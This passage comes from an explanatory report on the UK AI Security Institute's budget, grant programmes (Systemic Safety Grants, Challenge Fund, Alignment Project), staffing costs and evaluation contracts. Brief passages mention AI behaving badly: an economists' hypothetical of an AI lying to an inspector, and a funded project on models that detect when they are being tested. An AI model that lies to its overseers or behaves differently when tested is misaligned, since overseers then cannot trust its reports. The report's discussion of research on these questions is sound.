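Allocations are not a reliable guide to actual spending either. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, an arm's length body that funds high-risk research, does have its own figures in the accounts. It was allocated £184 million for 2025-26, and its operating expenditure was £152 million, 17% less. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because operating expenditure excludes purchases of assets such as equipment. But a gap of the same proportion at the institute would be about £12 million, as much as some grant programmes cost in total.

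The institute's actual spending for 2026-27 will not be published until the summer of 2027 at the earliest, as DSIT published its last accounts in July. The figure may then appear in the Cabinet Office's accounts. DSIT included the £60 million for that year in its Main Estimate, drawn up two months before the government announced the institute's move, so it will need to transfer whatever is unspent to the Cabinet Office. If it does this through a Supplementary Estimate, the accompanying memorandum could show both the amount transferred and the first instalment of the £120 million.

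## What did the Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund pay for?

The Systemic Safety Grants paid for 20 one-year research projects on how society can cope with the risks of AI. The projects received at most £4 million of the £8.5 million that ministers had announced. The rest was meant for later phases, which do not appear to have opened. The Challenge Fund offered £5 million for research on AI security, but the institute does not appear to have published how many grants it made or what they were worth.

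### What "systemic" safety means

Most of the institute's early work was on model safety, the attempt to make AI models themselves less dangerous. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a set of questions and answers for applicants, describes systemic safety as the attempt to protect the society and infrastructure around the models.

Model safety researchers test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyber attack. Systemic safety researchers would instead study how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such attacks and how to protect it, including with AI, according to the AI Security Institute's introduction to the programme. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* gives fake images as another example. Researchers could look for ways to stop them spreading on online platforms, rather than changing the models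 that generate them.

The institute deliberately kept the scope broad. Applicants could propose work on the economy, infrastructure, education, media, law or health, as long as it concerned risks that the most advanced AI might create within two to five years. The institute's aims included building a research community in a new field and finding groups it had overlooked. Because the scope was broad, some of the money went to subjects that many AI safety funders would not count as AI safety, such as the effect of automation on operators' skills.

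### From £8.5 million to £4 million

Donelan announced up to £8.5 million for the grants at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), published the same day, set out a plan for about 20 exploratory grants, followed by "more substantial proposals".

Applications opened on 15 October, almost five months after the grants were announced. By then a general election had brought in a new government, which kept the total of £8.5 million but split it into phases. The first phase was worth £4 million, and the other £4.5 million would follow "in due course", according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The institute expected to fund around 20 projects with up to £200,000 each. Twenty grants of the maximum size would total £4 million, so the first phase may have cost less.

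The projects were due to start on 5 February 2025 and last 12 months, according to the AI Safety Institute's call for proposals, *Systemic Safety Grants*, so they fell into two financial years. If all 20 had started on time, received £200,000 each and spent it evenly, about £0.6 million would have been spent in 2024-25 and £3.4 million in 2025-26.

The institute would extend grants only in exceptional circumstances. Recipients had to cover any overspend themselves and report at once if their spending differed by more than 5% from the agreed plan for the year.

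### How the institute chose the projects

Two parts of UKRI ran the competition for the institute: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mainly funds university research, and Innovate UK, which supports innovation in business. They organised the peer review and administered the awards, but the institute made the final choice.

In May 2024 the government had also named the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, as a partner, but the October announcement named only EPSRC and Innovate UK. A team from the Turing later won one of the grants, which could have been a conflict of interest if the Turing had still been helping to run the competition.

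According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the programme attracted more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and non-profit organisations. Over 150 outside reviewers reduced these to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then judged the 82 on merit and potential impact. The institute picked 20, fewer than 7% of all applications.

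The institute had told applicants that it might select the shortlist partly at random, as some funders do to choose between proposals of similar quality. It did not mention random selection in its announcement of the results.

The shortlist had 82 plausible proposals. Funding them all would have cost up to £16.4 million, and the full £8.5 million would have paid for about half of them.

### What the grants could pay for

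Project leads had to work for a UK university, business, charity or public body that could receive UKRI funding or government subsidies. Researchers without an employer could not apply. Each lead could submit only one application. Researchers abroad could join as co-leads, and up to 30% of a grant, or £60,000 of the maximum £200,000, could go to international partners.

Academic organisations could claim costs under EPSRC's ordinary rules, and all other applicants under Innovate UK's. Applicants needed only a rough budget at first, and the 82 on the shortlist had until 9 January 2025 to supply a detailed one. The grants normally covered 80% of the full economic cost of subcontracted work. Full economic cost includes a share of overheads such as buildings.

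UKRI paid each award to the lead organisation, which passed on any share due to partners abroad. DSIT's monthly spending lists are therefore unlikely to show the individual grants.

Recipients kept the rights to their work, but had to make reasonable efforts to share their findings with the public and release any software under an open source licence. They also had to report progress every quarter. UKRI and the institute could suspend payments if the reports were late or poor.

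### What the 20 projects produced

Universities took part in 17 of the 20 projects. The other three grants went to the Alan Turing Institute, to Newtons Tree for work on language models in clinical care, and to the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and its partner, Emlyn Square. The projects' subjects included AI in judicial decisions, AI agents in telecoms networks and the use of synthetic data to develop self-driving vehicles. The institute's announcement gives the maximum grant, £200,000, but not the amount awarded to each project.

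Oxford researchers were involved in three of the projects. Adel Bibi's team set out to test and certify the safety of AI agents that can send emails or make bank payments. Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, from the law faculty, worked on AI that helps people with difficult personal decisions. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* describes both projects but wrongly calls the institute's list of grant recipients a "new national strategy".

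The published results of three other projects give an idea of what up to £200,000 could buy.

**PRIV-LOC** went to the University of Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology in Australia. The team studied whether vision-language models, which process both images and text, can work out where someone took a photo. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge et al., 2025) found that current models did poorly on generic street-level images but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media content. Accuracy on these images is more worrying because they are the kind people share.

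The campaign group Privacy International also took part in the project, which led to the group's report on the legal and social risks, *Nowhere to Hide*. The report warns that removing the GPS data from a photo no longer hides where it was taken, and that the police, companies or stalkers could exploit this. Two UKRI programmes also supported the project, so the institute did not pay for all of it.

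The **C3Infer** grant went to Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi at Imperial College London. They worked on ways to keep data private when an AI model runs on someone else's computer. Some processors can already create sealed-off virtual machines whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. But an AI service often has several parts that exchange data, and each exchange could leak some of it. The team's website, *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference*, describes ways to restrict and verify these exchanges. One of the project's papers, by Sina Abdollahi and colleagues, is about secure communication between virtual machines on Arm processors.

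A grant for research on **AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents** went to Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell at the Alan Turing Institute. In February 2026, about when the grant was due to end, the Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security published a report on the subject. Its main conclusion, according to Horton (2026) in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, is that the government's plans for terror attacks and similar crises cannot cope with the speed and scale of AI-generated false information. The researchers called for clear rules on how officials should respond. Stockwell commented on the findings in The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*, adding that AI could also help to protect democracy in a crisis. The subject, the timing and Stockwell's involvement suggest that the grant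 paid for at least part of the report.

These are reasonable results for small grants. A £200,000 grant covers perhaps two researchers for a year, including overheads, and the institute had asked for exploratory work and proofs of concept.

### Did the second phase happen?

The institute had planned to use the first projects to decide what to fund next. One of its main measures of success was whether they identified "promising directions for larger grants in Phase 2". When applicants asked how to get Phase 2 funding, it told them only that more information would come later.

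Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported in October 2024 that the initial £4 million would increase to £8.5 million as the scheme progressed. But the increase depended on the institute launching further phases, and there is no sign of an official call for applications, a list of recipients or a payment.

By mid-2025 the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page listed the programme as closed to applications, with 20 projects under way, and did not mention a second phase. That omission alone proves little, because the first projects still had more than six months to run. But they were due to finish in February 2026, and as of October 2026 the institute does not appear to have invited bids for the larger grants.

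The institute may have used the missing £4.5 million for the Challenge Fund instead. That fund was worth £5 million, a similar sum, and its subjects overlapped with systemic safety. The timing counts against this explanation. The institute launched the fund in March 2025, a month after the first systemic projects were due to start, so it could not yet have learned anything from them. No official document links the two sums. If they were the same money, adding the £8.5 million to the £5 million would count £4.5 million twice.

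### The Challenge Fund

The UK government announced the £5 million Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so the fund could pay for 25 grants of the maximum size or 100 of the minimum size.

My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four research priorities: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. The institute later set up a separate programme for alignment, the Alignment Project. Societal resilience, which includes protecting financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, is the priority closest to the Systemic Safety Grants.

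The institute also accepted proposals on other questions in AI security. It gave priority to research that would not happen without its money.

The Challenge Fund's rules differed from those of the Systemic Safety Grants. Project leaders could be based in any country but had to work for an academic institution or a non-profit organisation, so businesses could not apply. The institute also handled the applications itself. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and those on the shortlist then developed a full proposal with a member of the institute's staff, called a research sponsor. This probably brought the projects closer to the institute's own research than an open competition would have.

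The AI Security Institute shortened its planned decision times within a few months. The original call, *AISI Challenge Fund*, allowed up to 12 weeks for shortlisting and another 12 for decisions on full applications. This conflicted with the government's promise to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. By mid-2025 the institute was aiming to shortlist in two to four weeks and decide within four weeks of receiving a full application.

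The institute also changed its payment rules. It first planned to pay at the end of a project, after approving a final report, although it would consider earlier part payments. Under those terms, a small charity might have had to pay salaries for months before it received anything. The institute later offered monthly payments in arrears and, in exceptional cases, one payment in advance.

It is much less clear what the Challenge Fund paid for. The AI Security Institute (2025) advertised it on the government's contracts website in March 2025 and posted a second notice in July (AI Security Institute, 2025). Both notices give 1 August 2025 as the closing date, and neither lists any awards. Each says that the institute may still be considering applications or may have had no suitable offers, but this is standard wording for closed notices, so it isn't evidence that the fund made no grants. The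 project dates don't help either, because both notices give 1 April 2026 as the start and the end.

The institute does not appear to have published the number of Challenge Fund grants, their recipients or their total value, so it is unclear whether any of the £5 million was left over. DSIT could have used leftover money for other research, moved it into the next year or returned it, and its 2025-26 accounts would not necessarily show which. Some of the cost may also have fallen in 2026-27, since projects from the last applications would have started in about October 2025.

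Ministers announced up to £13.5 million for the two programmes, or £9 million if the Challenge Fund replaced the later phases of the Systemic Safety Grants. The 20 systemic projects are the only recipients the institute is known to have named. By spring 2026, UKRI had probably paid them most of what it owed, but the exact amount is not public.

| Programme, £ million | Announced | Awarded | Paid |
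|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants, first phase | 4.0 | Up to 4.0 | Unknown |
| Systemic Safety Grants, later phases | Up to 4.5 | None known | None known |
| Challenge Fund | 5.0 | Unknown | Unknown |

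## Who paid for the Alignment Project, and what did it fund?

The institute and 14 other funders paid for the Alignment Project, the institute's largest known grant programme. By February 2026 they had pledged about £27 million and chosen 60 projects in eight countries. The institute does not appear to have published its own share, which was probably between £3.5 million and £14.5 million.

### How the fund works

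Alignment research aims to make AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The Alignment Project supports work on two problems, which the Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and the second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

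Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million, although the UK government's official listing, *The Alignment Project*, allowed larger ones. The usual maximum is five times that of the institute's two earlier programmes. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations in any country could apply. People without an employer could also apply, and the institute would usually pair them with an organisation to receive the money.

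Alignment Project grants cover all eligible costs, including salaries and some overheads, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Recipients own what they invent, but the project gets a free worldwide licence to use it. Grants are paid monthly in arrears, as in the later version of the Challenge Fund.

Researchers could also ask for prepaid credits for renting cloud computers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered up to £5 million of these credits. Experiments on large models often need more computing power than a university has, so for some projects the credits could matter as much as the cash.

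Companies could also apply, but the institute offered them introductions to private investors instead of grants. Any investor would receive a share of the business in return. The February 2026 announcement of the first awards does not mention any investments made this way.

### From £15 million to £27 million

Peter Kyle launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with "over £15 million" (about $20 million), according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave less to technical alignment projects the year before, about $12 million.

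On 20 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in India, ministers raised the total to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists only one contribution to the increase, £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other £6.4 million or so came from unnamed sources, which may include earlier funders as well as Microsoft and the four other partners that joined at the same time.

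| Type | Funder | Joined | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK public bodies | AI Security Institute | July 2025 | Unknown |
| | UKRI | July 2025 | Unknown |
| | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | July 2025 | Unknown |
| Foreign governments | Canada | July 2025 | Up to C$1 million (about £0.5 million) |
| | Australia | February 2026 | Unknown |
| Companies | AWS | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in credits |
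| | Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing, value unknown |
| | OpenAI | February 2026 | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) |
| | Microsoft | February 2026 | Unknown |
| Foundations and other philanthropic funders | Schmidt Sciences | July 2025 | Unknown |
| | Halcyon Futures | July 2025 | Unknown |
| | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | February 2026 | Unknown |
| | Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | Unknown |
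| Venture investors | Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | Unknown |
| | Sympatico Ventures | February 2026 | Unknown |

The known cash contributions, from OpenAI and Canada, come to about £6.1 million. That leaves £20.9 million of the £27 million without a published source, or £15.9 million if that total includes all the AWS credits.

Some of this money never passes through the institute. For example, the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives its contribution through CIFAR, a research charity, and only to researchers in Canada (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). CIFAR funds the Canadian projects itself. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's grant. The £27 million is therefore the size of a coalition's programme and shouldn't be added to the institute's budget.

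The Canadian sums are also easy to misread, because Canadian sources write them with a plain dollar sign. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* calls the whole fund a "$29-million research initiative", which matches the £15 million only if the dollars are Canadian. At that rate, about C$1.9 to the pound, Canada's C$1 million is worth about £0.5 million.

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that CIFAR gave four projects C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000. Extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so CIFAR would have to exceed its C$1 million commitment or extend only two projects.

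### The institute's own share

The only way to estimate the institute's cash contribution is to subtract what other funders gave from the £15 million launch total. The result depends heavily on whether that total included the AWS credits and how much the six other launch partners gave (UKRI, ARIA, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund), both of which are unknown.

The low estimate below counts the credits as part of the £15 million and assumes, without a published figure, that each of the six partners gave £1 million. The high estimate adds the credits to the £15 million and assumes that the six partners added nothing to the total. That could be true of Anthropic's computing or the Safe AI Fund's investments, but is unlikely for all six.

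| £ million | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total at launch | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| AWS credits | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Canada | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Six other launch partners | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Institute's own cash | 3.5 | 14.5 |

The upper half of this range is more likely. The institute told applicants that it had £15 million "available for distribution" to research proposals, which sounds like cash, and Davidson lists the credits as an addition to the fund. If the total excludes the credits, £1 million from each of the six partners would still leave £8.5 million for the institute to pay. But one large contribution from ARIA or Schmidt Sciences could bring the institute's share well below that.

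Both estimates include no new money from the institute in February 2026, because it attributed the increase to the coalition's partners in its announcement. If the institute did provide the £6.4 million that has no named source, its share could be as high as £20.9 million.

The UK government funds at least some of the grants. The ELLIS Institute (2026), an AI research centre in Tübingen, Germany, names DSIT as the funder of its project on models that can detect when they are being tested. The grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years.

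This is longer than the institute had planned. It recommended 6 to 24 months for projects in general, but 4 to 6 months for those it funded directly. It gave no reason for the shorter range, but the government's accounting year may explain it, since a four-month project that began in early December would finish just before the year ended. The German grant means that DSIT either relaxed this recommendation or passed on a co-funder's money. If it passed on a co-funder's money, a grant in DSIT's name would not be good evidence of what the institute itself contributed.

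### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to send a short expression of interest. More than 800 did so, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute had scheduled about a week to screen them.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required these first proposals to be relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and the team to be capable of doing the work on the budget it requested. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight.

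Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to write a full application with advice from a research sponsor, as in the Challenge Fund. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed these applications. The sponsors had no vote, because the institute did not want them to favour teams they had helped. The funders chose 60 applications, which is 59% of the shortlist but no more than 7.5% of all those submitted. The overall success rate was close to that of the Systemic Safety Grants, although the Alignment Project was open to applicants worldwide and offered much larger sums.

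The institute had planned to tell applicants the results between 5 and 19 November. Ministers announced the awards three months later, on 20 February. Some teams may have heard earlier, since the ELLIS Institute published news of its award on 10 February.

One of the grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which the UK government described as leading the project. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but not necessarily a serious one. The institute said it would consider such conflicts from the first stage, and its account of the selection process gives the advisers no role in choosing projects.

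### Three projects from different fields

The institute wanted ideas from researchers who had never worked on alignment, and it got projects in fields such as economics, physics and statistics.

**Economics.** Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. A well-designed auction, for example, gives bidders a reason to offer what an item is worth to them. The team wants to find similar rules for AI systems. In part of the project, they model how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates.

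The team will also study memory. A developer can decide what an AI system remembers, which an employer can't do with an employee. Suppose an inspector asks a system the same question twice to find out whether it is lying. A person could remember the first answer and repeat it, but if the inspector erased the system's memory between the questions, it would have to invent the same lie again, which might be harder. This invented example shows why economists' models of human behaviour may need to change before they can apply to AI.

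**Physics.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make AI training more predictable. During training, a program called an optimiser adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Many different sets of numbers give similarly low errors, and it is hard to predict which set the optimiser will reach. Two models could therefore do equally well in training but behave differently in a new situation.

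Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent. It treats training like the movement of a ball over hills and valleys, where height represents error. With an ordinary optimiser, the ball loses energy and settles in a valley, but with theirs it keeps its energy and continues moving, and physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in any area.

The project will first test whether this works at a useful scale, including on a modified transformer, the design behind most language models. The researchers will then try to use the predictability to steer training towards aligned behaviour. This step is more speculative, because someone would still have to know which settings produce an aligned model.

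In statistics, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta studies failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of producing no dangerous answers. But if the public sends the model 100 million prompts a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers in that time.

Jiang's project will use statistical methods from other fields that deal with rare events, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where she is a fellow. If the methods work, developers could estimate the risk of failures without waiting for them to happen, and could tell whether a new version of a model is safer than the last. Her grant is one of the four Canadian grants, so it is worth C$165,000 (about £85,000) for the first year.

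### Was the £27 million awarded or only available?

In February 2026 the UK government and the AI Security Institute both described the £27 million as "available". In June the institute still called the project "a global fund of over £27 million". By mid-August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* page stated that "over £27 million were awarded" to more than 60 projects in the first round.

The August figure is possible, because 60 grants from a £27 million total would average £450,000, well within the normal range. Some were probably much larger, since the German grant pays for a total of ten years of researchers' time. The coalition may also have made a few more awards after February, as the count changed from 60 projects to "over 60".

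OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's contribution would pay for more projects "in the current round", so the coalition was not saving that money for a second round either.

But the February announcement does not give the value of individual grants, and the August total may include computing credits. "Awarded" may also be a mistake for "available". It is safest to say that the coalition made £27 million available, and that the institute later reported awarding all of it.

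The amount paid is certainly lower, because the grants are paid in arrears. A two-year project that began in February 2026 and spent its grant evenly would have received about a third of the money by the end of October.

### What happened to the second round?

The UK government and the institute had both promised that a second round would open in summer 2026, and the institute repeated this on its website in March. But by mid-August the website carried a notice that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026".

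The institute did not give a reason. The simplest explanation is that the first round had used up the money, so a new round would have needed new contributions. The institute's own budget for 2026-27 was also lower than the year before. The break-up of DSIT may also have contributed, since the government announced it in July, when the institute should have been preparing to open applications. Neither explanation has been officially confirmed.

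The institute does not appear to have announced a replacement by October either. The August notice says the institute expects to run "further academic grant programs" but gives no date, subject or budget. The £120 million in the October Budget could pay for one, but the Treasury did not promise any grants.

The delay matters most to the teams the institute turned down. More than 700 applications failed in the first round, and the institute had encouraged unsuccessful applicants to revise their proposals for future rounds.

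### Does company money compromise the fund?

OpenAI and Anthropic both help pay for the Alignment Project, and the institute already depends on them for access to their models, which it tests. If it also hopes for their money, its staff may be more reluctant to publish an embarrassing test result or fund research the companies dislike. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the project's £27 million, so losing it would noticeably shrink the fund.

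The fund's rules allow funders some influence. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so a company could refuse to support a project even if the reviewers liked it. Rules on publishing results also vary between funders, and the institute advised applicants to check them before sharing their findings. Transformer noted at the launch that Zico Kolter, one of the fund's advisers, is on OpenAI's board.

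OpenAI says its grant did not influence the selection process and only allowed the coalition to fund more projects that had already passed review. The dates partly support this, since applications closed five months before OpenAI's contribution became public. But the claim comes from the donor, and OpenAI and the coalition may have been talking for some time before the announcement.

There is also a good argument for taking the money. AI companies profit from the systems that create the risks, so it is reasonable for them to help pay to reduce those risks. If they spent the money on their own staff, they would choose the research themselves. OpenAI argues that outside teams can test assumptions and pursue theoretical ideas that do not fit any one company's plans. Outside researchers also need computing power and access to models, which the companies are well placed to provide.

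LawZero's grant is some evidence that the companies have not captured the fund, because LawZero's Scientist AI is quite different from the agents that AI companies are selling. One part of Scientist AI proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checking part to act as little as possible on its own goals, to reduce the risk of deception. Quinn thought LawZero's inclusion made the programme more credible (*OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*).

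Quinn mainly criticized the amount. He called £27 million "a rounding error" beside what companies spend on AI development, and questioned how seriously the funders took the effort. OpenAI was close to a deal that valued it at $850 billion, and its $7.5 million grant was less than 0.001% of that. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company can't spend its valuation and OpenAI also pays for its own safety research. Still, a grant that small relative to the company's value made OpenAI one of the largest known contributors to a public research fund.

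Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud company Civo, raised a different objection. In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), he welcomed the investment but warned that foreign technology companies could gain "undue influence" over how Britain governs its data. He was concerned about who owns the computers and where the data is, not which research gets funded. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because Civo competes with AWS and Microsoft.

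OpenAI's money probably did not distort the first round, because it arrived late. The influence of Anthropic and AWS is harder to judge. They joined before applications opened, but their known contributions are in computing, which gives them less control over the choice of projects than cash would. The risk of distortion would be greater in a second round if companies were involved from the start and the institute could not run it without their money. The institute could address many of these concerns by publishing who paid for each grant and whether any funder had turned down a project that the reviewers recommended.

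## How is the budget divided between in-house work and grants?

The AI Security Institute probably grants between 5% and 18% of its budget to outside researchers. If research contracts count too, the range is 9% to 22%. The rest pays for the institute's own work, mainly staff, computing and tests of AI models. DSIT does not appear to have published a breakdown, so these shares are estimates based on job advertisements, contract notices and the terms of the grants.

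### What the staff cost

The technical team grew from 14 researchers in autumn 2023 to more than 100 by the time of DSIT's 2026 annual report. In February 2024, AISI reported that it had taken on 23 researchers since October.

The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams, but does not appear to publish their size. The nearest official figure dates from February 2024, when the junior minister Saqib Bhatti told an MP that the institute and DSIT's AI policy directorate had roughly 200 officials between them. Many of them worked on other things, such as regulation.

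*Misuse Red Team*, an AISI job advertisement from September 2026, lists five levels of technical staff, with salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. Each salary consists of a base salary and a technical allowance. AISI also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary alone, and pays employer National Insurance, a payroll tax, at 15% of the part of each salary above £5,000.

The table adds these costs together, using the middle of each salary band. At Level 5, for example, the salary is £110,000, the pension contribution is 28.97% of £61,620, and National Insurance is 15% of £105,000.

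| Level | Salary | Base salary | Pension | National Insurance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £70,000 | £39,850 | £11,500 | £9,750 | £91,300 |
| 4 | £90,000 | £47,355 | £13,700 | £12,750 | £116,500 |
| 5 | £110,000 | £61,620 | £17,900 | £15,750 | £143,600 |
| 6 | £130,000 | £74,605 | £21,600 | £18,750 | £170,400 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £21,600 | £21,000 | £187,600 |

If the institute has 100 technical staff and their average cost is that of a Level 5 employee, they cost £14.4 million a year in total. A salary of £55,000 is a reasonable assumption for the other staff, since it is between the base salaries for Levels 4 and 5. With pension and National Insurance, each would cost about £78,400, so 100 of them would cost £7.8 million. The total pay bill would then be about £22 million.

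The number of staff is the weakest part of this estimate, so the next table varies it.

| Estimate | Technical staff | Other staff | Pay bill | Share of £60 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 at Level 4 | 50 | £15.6 million | 26% |
| Central | 100 at Level 5 | 100 | £22.2 million | 37% |
| High | 150 at Level 5 | 150 | £33.3 million | 56% |

The £60 million is the institute's allocation for 2026-27, before any money from the October Budget. The true share could be lower, because DSIT may have paid some policy and operations staff from its administration budget. But the estimate leaves out recruitment, travel, offices and senior managers on higher pay.

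The institute's technical salaries do not seem to have kept up with prices. An earlier advertisement, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, lists the same total of £125,000 to £135,000 for Level 6, with a base salary of £68,770. The base has since risen by 8%, but the institute cut the allowance by the same sum, so a new recruit at that level gets the same pay and a slightly better pension.

### Why thorough tests cost more

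Staff test most leading models by sending them tasks and recording what they do. Developers normally charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the cost depends largely on how many the model uses.

The institute used to stop its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after researchers raised the limit to 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it until the researchers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

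A low token limit makes models look weaker than they are. The researchers estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same success rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours. A minister who saw only the 2-hour estimate could badly underestimate the risk.

As a hypothetical example of the effect on costs, suppose the institute gives one model ten attempts at each of 78 cyber tasks, the number of tasks in one of its analyses, and pays £5 per million tokens. The table gives the cost if every attempt uses the full token limit.

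| Limit per attempt | Total tokens | Cost for one model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1.95 billion | £9,750 |
| 50 million | 39 billion | £195,000 |
| 100 million | 78 billion | £390,000 |
| 1 billion | 780 billion | £3.9 million |

The last row is extreme, but the research organisation Epoch AI has already let a model use up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild a piece of software. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take to do it. A task that takes a person an hour needs millions of tokens, and one that takes a week needs billions. Testing models properly will therefore cost more as they become able to do longer tasks, even if the number of models stays the same.

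Several things reduce the bill. Many attempts succeed or fail early, and the price of a token tends to fall over time. The institute has also released optstop, a tool that ends a test once the result is precise enough. Developers may give the institute free tokens along with early access, but neither side appears to have published the terms. Free tokens would save money but make the institute more dependent on the companies it tests.

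The institute has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Until the October Budget, the institute had to pay for bigger tests with less money.

### Why supercomputer time may not appear in the budget

Priority access to the AI Research Resource is in-kind support, since other budgets pay for the machines. Similarly, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* lets projects apply for up to 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, but "No funding is provided". A GPU hour is one hour on one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

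Isambard-AI has 5,444 GPUs, according to the government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), so it can supply about 47.7 million GPU hours a year. If the institute used 5% of them, or 2.4 million hours, the same amount of time from a commercial supplier would cost £4.8 million at an assumed rental price of £2 an hour. None of this would appear in the institute's spending unless the machine's owners charged it for the time.

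However, supercomputer time cannot replace tokens for testing the best models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because the institute has to test those models on computers the companies control. It can use Isambard-AI for its own experiments and for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The £1.5 billion of public computing listed on the institute's website therefore does little to pay for the tests that are becoming more expensive.

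### What the institute buys from outside

The institute also hires outside firms and research organisations to design tests and study risks. DESNZ's *AISI ChemBio*, a notice for chemistry and biology work, describes a supplier that writes questions, draws up marking schemes and finds human experts to answer the same questions, so that the institute can compare the experts with the models.

Five contracts with published values come to £8.2 million:

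| Supplier | Work | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs | Cyber tests and advice | February to April 2024 | £293,151 |
| Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside tests | October 2024 to March 2025 | £2,300,000 |
| Faculty | Study of threats to safeguards | November 2024 to March 2025 | £298,630 |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on cyber and autonomous capabilities | From July 2025 | £5,000,000 |
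| RAND Europe | AI risks in critical infrastructure | January to July 2026 | £348,959 |

The Pattern Labs contract began at £195,434 and grew by half when the institute extended it, according to DSIT (2024). DSIT chose the firm without a competition. Pattern Labs later changed its name to Irregular, and in March 2026 Irregular and the institute published evidence that AI models show stronger cyber abilities when given larger token limits.

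Smarter Society probably passed on money from its contract to others. DSIT (2025) describes the work as the "administration" of a fund for buying tests from outside, but £2.3 million would be a lot for five months of administration. Two weeks after the contract began, the institute announced a bounty programme offering payment for new tests of dangerous capabilities. The dates and purpose match, so much of the money may have gone to the people who built those tests.

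The largest contract went to Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation that beat 17 other bidders. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the department first estimated the value at £2.5 million, half the final figure. The notice gives no end date. The other two contracts, in DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) and DSIT (2026), were much smaller and lasted about five and six months.

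The list is almost certainly incomplete. DSIT shared a purchasing team with the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), and the chemistry and biology notice names DESNZ as the buyer, so anyone who searched only for DSIT's contracts would miss it. The institute has also paid for some outside research that is hard to classify, such as Epoch AI's interviews with researchers about automating AI research.

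### The share granted out

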